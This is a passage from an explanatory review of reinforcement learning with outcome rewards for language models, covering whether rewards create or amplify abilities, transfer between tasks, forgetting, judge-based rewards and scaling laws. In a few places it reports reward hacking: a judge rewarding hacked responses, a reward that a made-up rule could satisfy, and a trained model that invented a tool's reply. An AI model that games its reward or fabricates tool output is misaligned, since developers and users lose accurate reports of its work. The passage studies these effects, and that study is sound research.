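For the reinforcement learning, the researchers started with a single letter, expanded it several times and gave the model the resulting string. The model had to write out a series of steps leading back to the letter. The reward was 1 if the steps were in the right format, each step started where the last one ended, and the final letter was correct, and 0 otherwise. The reward didn't depend on whether each step obeyed the rules, so the model could also have earned it by making up a rule.

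The model could write only 256 tokens. The ordinary solution, which applies one rule at a time, just fit at level 1, the easiest of five. Each later level added one step, so the solution was too long at levels 2 to 5. Training used only levels 1 to 3.

Before reinforcement learning, the researchers gave the model 1,024 attempts at each of 16 test problems per level. It solved 10 problems at level 1, three at level 2, one at level 3 and none at levels 4 and 5. After training, it could reliably solve problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts.

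Since every rule is known, a program could check each step the model wrote. Most of the improvement came from two kinds of valid shortcut. A "macro" step does several contractions in a row, such as turning qiq straight into a. A "parallel" step does separate contractions at once, such as turning ndiq into qs. For roughly the first 5,000 rounds of training, the model mainly got better at ordinary steps. Macro steps then became more common and overtook ordinary ones around round 12,500, while parallel steps developed later. By the end, most macro steps reused shortcuts the model had found earlier, so it had built up a stock of methods instead of relying on a new lucky guess each time.

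### Why imitating successes worked less well

Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a copy of the model by rejection fine-tuning. They had it attempt the same problems, then trained it to imitate its successful attempts. This copy improved faster at first than the one trained by reinforcement learning but then stopped improving, and the gap between them was widest on the hardest problems. It tried many shortcuts, but most of them broke the rules.

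The two methods treat failures differently. Suppose n of the G attempts at a problem succeed, and some type of step appears in a of the successes and b of the failures. GRPO makes that step more common if the following difference is positive and less common if it is negative:

$$\frac{a}{n}-\frac{b}{G-n}$$

For example, suppose two of four attempts succeed, and an invalid step appears in one success and both failures. The share of successes containing the step minus the share of failures containing it is 1/2 − 2/2, or −1/2, so GRPO discourages the step. Rejection fine-tuning trains only on the successes, so it teaches the model to reproduce the invalid step along with the rest of the successful attempt.

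With unlimited attempts, the two methods would initially push the model in the same direction. Failures help because real training uses small groups of attempts, where a useless step can easily appear in a successful one by chance.

### What the pretraining had to contain

The shortcuts appeared only after the right kind of pretraining. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how strongly the random chains favoured contractions. When contractions were rare and scattered, the model never reliably learned shortcuts. To test whether the number of contractions or their arrangement mattered, they trained another model on data with as many contractions overall but fewer in a row. It did about as badly as a model that had seen far fewer contractions. So the model needed practice carrying out several contractions in a row before rewards could teach it to compress them.

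They then repeated the test on Qwen3-4B, which had to simplify logic circuits. They replaced the names of the logical operations with meaningless symbols so that the model couldn't recall what it had read about them. They taught it to remove one gate at a time, then trained it with outcome rewards and a limit of 128 tokens. Before the outcome-reward training, it rarely solved circuits that were too long to simplify one gate at a time within that limit, even in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, with 16 attempts per circuit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at each of four increasing levels of difficulty. All of these solutions used a valid shortcut.

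The names of the variables changed from problem to problem, so the model hadn't just memorised strings. One shortcut it learned was to ignore an "exclusive or" of something with itself, which is always false. In 7 of 9 suitable circuits, it also applied a closely related shortcut that training had never required. But it didn't use a structurally different one, which simplifies "(X and Y) or X" to X, in any of 11 opportunities.

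This is the best evidence so far that outcome rewards can build a procedure that a base model didn't have, though a modest one. The base model couldn't solve the hard problems mainly because the ordinary solution was too long. Training taught it a faster way to do something it partly knew how to do, a bit like a student learning to do two lines of algebra at once. Most of the training problems were short enough to solve without shortcuts, which gave the model early successes to learn from.

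### Three starting points

Qu argues that it makes no sense to ask whether rewards create abilities without also asking what the model could already do. *Primitives and Paths* distinguishes three situations:

- Amplification. The model already produces complete solutions some of the time, and rewards make them more frequent. Pass@1 rises a lot and pass@k at large k rises little. Most of the results of Yue and colleagues fit here.
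- Limited by composition. The model has all the parts but rarely or never puts them together. Rewards can teach the combination if an occasional success occurs during training, as in the experiment by Yuan and colleagues.
- Limited by acquisition. The model lacks at least one of the parts. It then needs more pretraining or worked examples before rewards can do much.

Qu's experiments with three small models used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, so 12345 becomes 23451 and then 53451. Before training with rewards, the models had mastered both operations, but none solved a single combined test problem in 64 attempts. After training, two still scored zero, while the third, Gemma-3-1B, reached an average pass@1 of about 48%. The reward also required correct intermediate steps, so it was slightly stricter than an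 outcome reward.

Gemma could learn because, before training, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. These rare successes were enough to start the learning, even though Gemma had solved none of the test problems. So a model with a pass@k of zero on a test may still learn from rewards, and its ability to occasionally solve the training problems can matter more than its ability to solve the test problems.

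Qu's framework reconciles most of the findings, but missing parts are harder to measure than they seem. Some models learned the adding operation only from examples that combined it with the other operation. They scored close to zero when asked to do it alone, yet used it correctly in some longer solutions, and training with rewards improved these models considerably. Qu accepts that no one has yet shown that measuring the parts predicts anything beyond what the rate of complete successes predicts.

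### When does "rare" count as "absent"?

A language model gives every possible string of tokens a probability above zero, so a base model could in principle produce any answer by chance. If that counts as having an ability, training can never add one. A program that picked tokens at random could also produce any answer, given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that their base models succeed within a realistic number of attempts.

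*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) proposes a practical definition based on a model's accessible support, meaning the behaviours it can produce within a realistic budget. Training "elicits" an ability if it makes accessible behaviour more reliable, and "creates" one if it makes inaccessible behaviour accessible. This is more sensible than the strict definition, but whether an ability counts as elicited or created now depends on the budget. A solution that turns up once in 10,000 attempts would probably be missed at k = 256 but found at k = 100,000.

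Finite tests can also miss rare successes. If a model fails 256 independent attempts at a problem, its true success rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. After 1,024 failures, the limit is about 0.3%. Abdulsalam and colleagues have a stronger case because their model failed 1,024 times on each of 32 hard problems. If the success rate was the same for all 32, it was probably below 1 in 10,000.

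The number of attempts made in training might be a more informative threshold. In the experiment by Yue and colleagues, the model attempted each practice problem about 230 times. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the model would probably never have produced a solution to reinforce during training unless it was also improving on other problems. Pass@1024 counts such a problem as one the base model could already solve, but a trained model that solves it regularly has most likely learned something general from other problems.

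Amplifying an existing ability can also change performance more than the word "amplification" suggests. Li and Liu show that, under the usual penalty for departing from the base model, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer against a wrong one by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, that is a factor of about 22,000. If the base model gives a correct answer once in 22,000 attempts, the ideal policy would give it about half the time, although real training would still have to sample that answer before it could reinforce it.

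For many uses, a model's reliability matters more than the range of problems it can occasionally solve. A base model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts is useful for finding proofs if a proof checker can pick out the correct one, but it is nearly useless for giving advice that nobody can check or taking an action that allows only one attempt. Reliability also compounds over a long task. In the earlier 20-choice example, making each choice more reliable would count as amplification, but it would make a practically impossible task feasible.

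### Would AlphaZero count as amplification?

The strict definition of an existing ability isn't useful, because it would count all of AlphaZero's chess as present before training. Most people think of AlphaZero as a program that discovered something new, and Yue and colleagues contrast their own results with those of its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. But an untrained network also gives every legal move some probability, so by the strict definition, training only amplified what AlphaZero could already do. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, a random player would make one particular series of 40 moves about once in 10⁶² games.

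Pass@k gives a better answer when k is a realistic number of attempts. A random player would lose all of 1,024 games against Stockfish, whereas the trained AlphaZero hardly ever lost, so training added its ability.

However, AlphaZero learned through self-play against opponents of its own strength, so it never had to find a win against Stockfish by luck. Each cycle only had to reinforce the slightly better moves that its search had found. The improvement from one cycle to the next looks like amplification of existing abilities, but the total improvement over the untrained network looks like the creation of new ones. Li and Liu would also give much of the credit to search, which they treat as one of the mechanisms that can extend what a model can reach.

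The same could be true of language models. A run that ends soon after making existing solutions reliable will look as if it only amplified existing abilities. A longer run could add new ones if the model keeps getting problems slightly beyond what it can do, as in the curriculum of Cai and colleagues. Self-play provides such problems automatically in Go, but in most other subjects someone has to find them, along with a reliable way to check the answers.

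## How far training on rewarded tasks carries over to others

A program can check a sum, a formal proof or software with little compute and as often as training requires. It can't check legal advice, a lesson plan or a business strategy this way, because success takes years to appear, is expensive to measure or is partly a matter of taste. So for outcome rewards to produce broadly capable agents, either the skills a model learns on checkable tasks must transfer to other tasks, or developers must find usable rewards for those tasks too. Skills transfer, but unevenly and in ways that are hard to predict, and training on checkable tasks sometimes makes a model worse at others.

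### Imitation or reward

The first comparisons favoured outcome rewards over imitation. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Tianzhe Chu and colleagues trained models on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task, then changed the rules or the appearance of each task. Models trained with outcome rewards performed better after the changes than models trained to imitate correct solutions.

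In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues found that most existing open models tuned for mathematics had gained little on other tasks. They then trained copies of one model on mathematics alone, some with rewards and others by imitation. The copies trained with rewards improved on a wider range of tasks and lost less of their existing abilities.

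One likely reason that training with rewards causes less forgetting than imitation is that the model learns from its own answers. It can improve by making some of them more common, which takes a fairly small change. Imitation pulls the model towards someone else's way of writing on every token, whether or not that helps. Howard Chen and colleagues have since identified learning from the model's own output as a major factor in the difference.

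### The same training, opposite side effects

Later results are less tidy. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, with a reward for correct final answers. Each model made about 1.6 million attempts. The researchers then ran 18 tests, 14 of them outside mathematics. These are some of the scores before and after training, in percent:

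| Test | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
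| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| WildGuardTest (when to refuse a request) | 74.0 → 66.3 | 77.1 → 75.9 |

Qwen and Gemma both improved at mathematics, except that Gemma's score fell by 0.2 points on one test. Outside mathematics, Qwen improved on eight tests and got worse on six, while Gemma improved on four and got worse on ten. Their scores moved in opposite directions on eight of these 14 tests, though a few of those changes were under one point.

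The comparison is harder to interpret because Qwen was a base model, while Google had already trained Gemma to follow instructions. Qwen probably scored only 11.8% on simple questions about a passage because it wasn't giving short, direct answers, so some of its "transfer" may just reflect learning to answer questions. This doesn't explain Qwen's losses. In one ToolUse example, the trained model made the correct call, then invented the tool's reply and repeated the call, which the grader marked as wrong.

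Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training raised its score on AIME 2024, a math exam, from 33.1% to 46.2%, so training on one kind of checkable task helped with another. But its scores on tool use and following instructions fell slightly further.

Cheng and colleagues also trained both models to imitate 40,000 solutions by a larger Qwen model. Qwen then scored 63.0% on AIME 2024, far above the reward-trained version, but its scores fell on ten of the 14 other tests, and Gemma's fell on all 14. Both imitators scored 0% on a test of yes-or-no questions, where guessing would get about half right, so they had most likely stopped answering in the required form. That failure makes them less useful, but these two scores probably overstate how much ability they lost.

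### Why one strategy can help here and hurt there

Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results by supposing that a model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Rewards change how often it picks each strategy, and the new preferences spill over to other problems. In a simplified model with one practice problem x, a new problem x′ and a strategy z, they prove that

$$\pi_{\text{after}}(z\mid x') \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{before}}(z\mid x')\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(z\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(z\mid x)}\right]^{c}$$

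where c measures how similar the two problems look to the model. With many practice problems, their effects multiply.

For example, suppose that training raises the use of case-by-case search on the practice problem from 20% to 80%, and lowers the use of algebra from 80% to 20%. The ratios are 4 and 1/4. If c is 0.5, the ratios on the new problem are the square roots of these, 2 and 1/2. If the model also started at 20% search and 80% algebra on the new problem, it now uses each half the time. Assume that the right strategy always works. If the new problem needs search, the success rate rises from 20% to 50%, and if it needs algebra, the rate falls from 80% to 50%. The similarity between the problems is the same in both cases, so a developer can't predict from similarity alone whether training will help.

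The same theory suggests why imitation does more damage. Training on rewards strengthens all the strategies that solve the practice problems and preserves the model's original relative probabilities of using them, whereas imitation strengthens only the strategies the teacher happened to use.

Cheng and colleagues found some direct evidence of a shift in strategies. They had a language model classify the methods Qwen used in 16 answers to each of 240 questions, before and after its mathematics training. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a method that didn't appear in the original model's 16 answers to that question, though 16 answers are too few to establish that the method was new.

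The account also covers a case in which training on mathematics alone let models solve more of BoxNet, a set of planning puzzles in which coloured boxes have to reach their targets. Qwen's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and its pass@1024 (the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts) rose from 34% to 51%. Gemma's pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3%, but its pass@1024 rose from 16% to 30%. It became less reliable on the 16 puzzles it could already solve and started to solve 14 others, including one where its successes rose from 0 to 749. According to the theory, this happens when training makes a rare but useful strategy more common.

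This explanation plausibly accounts for past results, but developers can't yet use it to predict which skills a training run will damage. The theory assumes a fixed list of strategies and a fixed internal representation of each problem, and Cheng and colleagues didn't measure c in a real model.

### Forgetting with no change of task

A model can also lose skills that its training problems require. Cheng and colleagues tested Qwen on a programming problem that requires summing the differences between every pair of numbers in a list of up to 100,000. Before training, Qwen solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and one of its correct programs sorted the list first. After training on mathematics and programming, it failed all 1,024 attempts because every program it wrote was too slow, but its average success rate on the set of problems that included this one rose from 20% to 32%.

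*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model can lose a skill during training. Once the model solves a problem every time, that problem stops affecting the updates. Other problems keep changing the network, and nothing protects the old skill. If the success rate slips a little, failures reappear and the model can relearn. If the rate drops close to zero before the model relearns, there are no successes left to reinforce, and the skill may be lost permanently.

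To isolate the effect of training order, Shen and colleagues saved the better-than-average answers from reinforcement learning runs and trained fresh models to imitate them, one in the original order and one in random order. They then compared each problem's best success rate during training with its final one. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on programming, the original order raised success rates by an average of 41.8 points at their best, but 12.4 of those points were lost by the end of training. The model trained in random order gained 37.5 points and lost only 4.3, so it finished ahead. The original order caused more forgetting in all six settings they tried, but lower final accuracy in only four.

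In reinforcement learning, the model writes its answers during training, so a developer can't shuffle them all in advance, but can save earlier successes and mix them into later training. When Shen and colleagues did this, models forgot less, finished with similar or better accuracy, and solved more problems at least once. This suggests that forgetting is more an engineering problem than a basic limit on outcome rewards, at least for skills that appear in the training set, since saved successes can't protect skills that training never exercises.

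### Between mathematics and conversation

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended conversation. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base in eight ways, each with 5,000 prompts, varying only the prompts and the reward. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from many academic subjects, or ordinary chat requests. The reward came from a program that checked the answer, a small model that compared it with a reference answer, or a reward model, which is a network trained on human preferences to predict how much people will like a response.

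| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | AIME | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Program | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Academic | Comparison with reference | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Academic | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
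| Academic and chat | Comparison for academic, reward model for chat | 77.6 | 11.4 | 81.1 | 43.6 |
| Mathematics and chat | Program for mathematics, reward model for chat | 81.0 | 14.1 | 81.7 | 46.5 |
| Mathematics and chat | Reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Mathematics training raised programming scores by 24 points, though almost none of the prompts involved programming. Chat training helped with mathematics nearly as much as mathematics training did, except on the hardest problems. Transfer to conversation was weaker. The model had a win rate of 30–35% on AlpacaEval when trained with answer-checking, compared with 61% when trained on chat prompts with a reward model. Yin and colleagues found the same pattern with a model twice the size.

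Such different kinds of training produced almost the same gains in mathematics and programming, which is suspicious. Training on just 1,000 chat prompts was enough to reach 76.4% on MATH-500 and 83.5% on HumanEval. The simplest explanation is that Qwen already had these abilities and that almost any sensible training brings them out, much as random rewards did for an earlier Qwen model. Yin and colleagues checked that the model wasn't merely formatting its answers better. Reasoning errors on MATH-500 fell from 26.6% to about 20%, and formatting had caused few errors to begin with. But a model can reason more reliably without learning any new mathematics.

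The conversation scores depend heavily on which language model judges them. When Yin and colleagues switched judges, the chat-trained model's win rate fell from 61.2% to 21.9%, and the mathematics-trained model's from 29.9% to 8.9%. The ranking stayed the same, but the gains were smaller under the second judge.

### Rewards for work that no program can check

Because answer-checking improved conversation so much less, developers also try to reward open-ended work directly. They may use a reward model like the one above, a judge (usually a language model instructed to grade responses), or a rubric, which is a list of criteria that are each worth part of the reward.

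Whether a reward counts as an outcome reward depends on what it measures. Suppose a task is to produce a spreadsheet of last year's sales. If a program checks the finished file and finds eight of the ten required figures correct, a reward of 0.8 is an outcome reward with partial credit. If a language model reads the file and predicts that a manager would be happy with it, the reward still comes at the end, but it measures a predicted opinion rather than success. If the agent also earns points for opening the right folders, or if the judge grades its reasoning along the way, the reward is no longer an outcome reward. Many systems fall between these cases. For example, the reward model used by Yin and colleagues scored the entire response to a mathematics problem, including the working, without access to the correct answer.

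The main problem with a judge is that training amplifies its mistakes. Suppose a judge accepts every good answer and 5% of bad ones. If the model succeeds half the time, about 95% of the accepted answers are good. If it succeeds 1% of the time, only about 17% are, so most of the reward goes to bad answers. Judges are therefore least reliable on tasks the model can rarely do, where it has the most to learn. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) reports that a language-model judge sometimes rewarded hacked responses, although stronger starting models were less prone to the problem. DeepSeek limited its use of learned rewards in R1's training for the same reason.

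Better judges should help. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter judge that can run code. It checks a solution forwards, from the premises to the answer, and backwards, from the answer to the conditions of the problem. It learned first from example checks, then from an outcome reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Given 128 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, it picked a correct one 79.0% of the time, compared with 55.4% for a 70-billion-parameter reward model.

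But picking among finished solutions is easier for the judge than providing a training reward, because the model being trained has many chances to find the judge's weaknesses. The judge also learned from mathematics problems with known answers. Using it to grade legal advice would therefore depend on transfer too, since it would have to apply what it learned about checking proofs and sums.

### Agents in unfamiliar environments

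Agents that move to a new website, tool or simulated world have to deal with new controls as well as new problems. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models in one of five text environments and tested them in the other four. The environments were online shopping, web search, household chores, a crafting game and a grid world, and two of them gave denser rewards than a simple pass or fail. Training in the household environment raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score there from 27% to 92%. Averaged across the five training environments, the model's gain in environments it hadn't trained in was only 3.4 points.

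That average combines large gains and large losses. Training on search raised the shopping score from 29% to 47%, apparently because the agent had learned to write better queries and pick out relevant details. Training in the grid world lowered the shopping score to 10%. The grid world lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to rely on the list. Agents trained in several environments one after another, though, mostly kept their earlier skills.

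Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, got worse results with Llama-3.1-8B. In one set of experiments, the model first learned from examples of three of the four environments, then trained with rewards in a single one. These are its success rates in percent:

| Trained with rewards on | ALFWorld (chores) | WebShop (shopping) | Sokoban (box puzzle) | SciWorld (laboratory) |
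|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | **82.5** | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | **67.0** | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | **49.8** | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | **38.2** |

All 12 scores in environments without reward training fell. One reason this differs from Xi and colleagues' result may be that the Llama model had only just learned some of these skills from examples, so its scores had further to fall.

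The losses were smallest after training on SciWorld and Sokoban, which need long plans and show the agent a lot of information. Realism didn't matter much, since Sokoban, an abstract box puzzle, did less harm than simulated chores. Four environments are too few to establish the cause, so Liu and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of information by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to what the agent saw in training. For agents trained on WebShop, this raised the chores score from 17.0% to 25.8%, which was higher than before training. An agent that has to ignore irrelevant details seems to rely less on the quirks of one environment.

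Results with much larger models are more encouraging. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 programming tasks without further imitation. The reward was the share of hidden checks that the finished work passed, or zero if the agent had broken something that used to work. Scores rose on all six outside benchmarks, for example from 31.0% to 43.4% on adding features to existing software. The model also completed 5 of 20 projects meant to take many hours, far longer than anything in training, up from 1 before. It improved with two sets of agent software that it hadn't trained with, too.

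The original model's failures were mostly near misses. On the feature-adding benchmark, the median failed attempt already passed 86% of the target tests. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model learned to finish work properly, by covering every requirement and testing against the specification, but gained little new knowledge. These habits could be useful in many jobs, but all six benchmarks involve programming or command-line work. The results also come from a single training run by Surge AI, the company that built the training tasks, on a model that had already been trained extensively.

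An earlier experiment from the same company found gains on tasks that differed more from the training tasks. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model on 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, files and web pages. None involved software engineering. The model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, which requires fixing real software, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. The share of attempts in which it ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%.

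This transfer can't be credited to rewards alone. The model solved so few of the office tasks at first that it had to start by imitating 3,000 successful attempts by Kimi K2.6, and it could have picked up the habit of testing from that model. The reward also gave unsuccessful attempts up to 0.4 points for making tool calls, using several different tools and ending normally. Mehta and colleagues didn't test the two stages separately, so we can't tell how much outcome rewards contributed to this transfer, the widest between agentic tasks in these studies.

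## How performance grows with compute, and what it costs

Sutton's case for general methods is that they keep improving as computing gets cheaper. For outcome rewards, the strength of that case depends on how much extra compute improves performance and on what else has to grow with it. Researchers study the first question with scaling laws, formulas they fit to small training runs to predict the results of larger ones. Pretraining has had such laws since 2020, and they let developers estimate how good a large model will be before paying to train it. The equivalents for reinforcement learning are newer and less settled.

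### Agents trained from scratch

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for scaling laws in two games, Craftax and the space shooter Starpilot. They trained randomly initialised networks with A2C, a standard algorithm that learns a policy and value estimates together, and measured compute in arithmetic operations.

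1. At seven budgets from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations, they tried 49 combinations of learning rate and batch size on networks of four sizes, and fitted formulas for how the best settings change with the budget.
2. With those settings, they trained networks of many sizes at six budgets up to 10¹⁸ operations, ten times each, to find the best size for each budget.
3. They fitted a performance law to the results up to 10¹⁷ operations and tested it at 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹.

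The best use of ten times the compute was to train a network that took about 2.7 times as much compute to run per step, for about 3.7 times as many steps.

Raw game scores extrapolated badly, especially in Craftax, because points don't track skill smoothly. An agent can improve for a long time at something worth little, then reach a part of the game where points come quickly. Zheng and colleagues therefore converted the scores to Elo ratings. Each agent played the same 1,024 reserved levels separately, and for every pair of agents, the higher score on a level counted as a win. In Craftax, the fitted line rises by about 224 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute, so an agent with ten times the compute of another should outscore it on about 78% of levels. In Starpilot, the figure is 241 points, or about 80% of levels.

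Elo makes the trend smooth partly by discarding information, since winning a level by one point counts as much as winning it by fifty. The line was also slightly too optimistic at the largest budget, where the agents in both games fell about 80 Elo points short of the prediction. In Craftax, the last tenfold increase added only about 98 points, less than half the fitted slope. (The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers tried many network sizes at 10¹⁸ operations and only one at 10¹⁹.)

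The largest Craftax agent scored 54.0%, compared with 20.6% for the best earlier published result. It trained on 135 billion frames, about 34 times as many as the earlier agent. This is good evidence that a generic algorithm can use compute to gain skill without human examples. It is weaker evidence about outcome rewards, because Craftax rewards many achievements along the way. It also provides little evidence about broad capability, because each agent learned one game.

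Zheng and colleagues doubt that every environment has a scaling law. In Craftax, a larger network was ahead of a smaller one at 10¹⁴ operations, behind at 3 × 10¹⁴ and ahead again at 10¹⁵. Their explanation is that the agents first learned to fight enemies, then learned to find the entrance to the next level and stopped fighting, although fighting still earned points. Replacing one skill with another doesn't require a larger network, and the smaller network got more practice from the same compute. An environment rich enough to produce a broadly capable agent would presumably have far more sources of reward, and so more chances for one skill to displace another.

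### An S-shaped curve for language models

For language models, the most thorough measurements come from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. The share of new problems that the model solved followed an S-shaped curve:

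$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

C is the compute used for reward training, R₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is the limit the success rate approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

For example, suppose R₀ is 20%, A is 60%, C_mid is 1,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. The model reaches 40% after 1,000 GPU-hours, 56% after 10,000 and 59.6% after 100,000. The last 90,000 hours add less than 4 points, so after 10,000 hours a developer should look for a way to raise A instead of adding compute.

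Khatri and colleagues varied one design choice at a time:

| Change | Main effect |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| A different formula for limiting each update | Higher ceiling |
| Room for 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| Larger batches | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| A much larger model | Higher ceiling, and it passed the small model with a sixth of the compute |
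| Writing new attempts while the network updates | Faster, with about the same ceiling |
| Different ways of scaling the advantages | Little difference |

The ScaleRL training recipe combines the best design choices. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run accurately predicted the result after 100,000. Some competing recipes did better than others with little compute but levelled off at lower performance, so a small-scale comparison can pick the wrong method. DeepSeek also used about 100,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, on older chips, which was under 4% of the compute for its pretraining.

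Effects on ceiling and speed are less distinct than they appear in the table. When Khatri and colleagues removed the components of ScaleRL one at a time, most versions reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. The more precise arithmetic added 9 points on its own but made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the other improvements were in place, though it still helped the larger model.

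A is also the ceiling for one model trained with one recipe on one set of problems, not for outcome rewards in general. Many runs cover only the middle of the S-shaped curve, where success rises almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. Cheng and colleagues found that predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics and noisier in programming and planning, but doubling the compute is a short extrapolation.

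### How to divide the compute

A developer with a fixed budget can practise on more problems at once, make more attempts at each one or update the model more often. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, write the total number of attempts as

$$C = B_p \cdot n \cdot M$$

where B_p is the number of problems per update, n is the number of attempts at each problem and M is the number of updates. With about a million attempts in total and 32 problems per update, 8 attempts per problem leave room for 4,096 updates, while 512 attempts leave room for only 64.

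In experiments that took about 120,000 GPU-hours on three small models, the best number of attempts per problem rose with the compute budget and then levelled off. Runs with few attempts per problem improved quickly and then stalled, partly because problems interfere with one another. The model ended up almost never solving some problems that it had initially solved 30–60% of the time. More attempts per problem spread the improvement more evenly.

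On easy problems, the extra attempts mostly helped the model solve the same problem four times out of four, while on problems it had solved at most 6% of the time, they mostly helped it succeed at least once in four. So the same algorithm can amplify existing abilities or widen coverage, depending on the training problems. Surprisingly, average scores on the hard problems peaked at a smaller n. The model failed every attempt at many of those problems, and updating often on the ones it could solve worked better than continuing to try the rest.

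The larger decision is how to split compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this split with language models that play chess. The models had 5 million to 1 billion parameters and learned first to predict moves in human games, then to imitate computer-generated lines of analysis. Finally, they practised on puzzles, with a reward of 1 if every move in the solution was correct and 0 otherwise.

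Models that were better at predicting human moves solved more puzzles after the same amount of reward training. At the largest reward budget, the models' ranking by prediction error almost exactly matched their ranking by final score. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster during reward training. The best share of compute to use for reward training grew with total compute, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. Shen and colleagues found the same links between pretraining and reward training in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text.

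Human data and outcome rewards therefore look more like complements than substitutes, at least at these budgets. Training on rewards helps less if it starts too early, and with pretraining alone, each extra game eventually helps less. These results concern the most efficient way to train small language models. They don't show that human games are necessary, since AlphaZero learned chess without any.

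### Ord's case that rewards are inefficient

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has made the best-known argument that reward training will soon become too expensive to scale. It has two parts. A pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit of information, and in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord compares this with pretraining. For most of pretraining, each token provides about 3 bits of information that the model couldn't already predict. An outcome reward provides at most 0.0001 bits per token for an attempt of 10,000 tokens, and at most 0.000001 for an attempt of a million. Ord estimates that reward training yields between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per unit of compute than pretraining.

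Ord acknowledges that these are limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn. Bits also differ in value. Knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful for that task, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment rarely is. Ord guesses that the drawback will be a lack of breadth, with rewards deepening the skills that developers choose to train, while pretraining improves thousands of others at once. The uneven transfer in later experiments fits this guess reasonably well.

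The other part is an estimate from published charts. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), reasons as follows:

1. When OpenAI let its first reasoning model, o1, use 100 times as much compute to answer, its accuracy on AIME problems rose from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times as much compute for reward training, accuracy rose only from about 33% to 66%.
2. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training would take 10,000 times the compute. The curve for the next model, o3, roughly agrees, with a rise from 26% to 88% over a ten-thousandfold increase.
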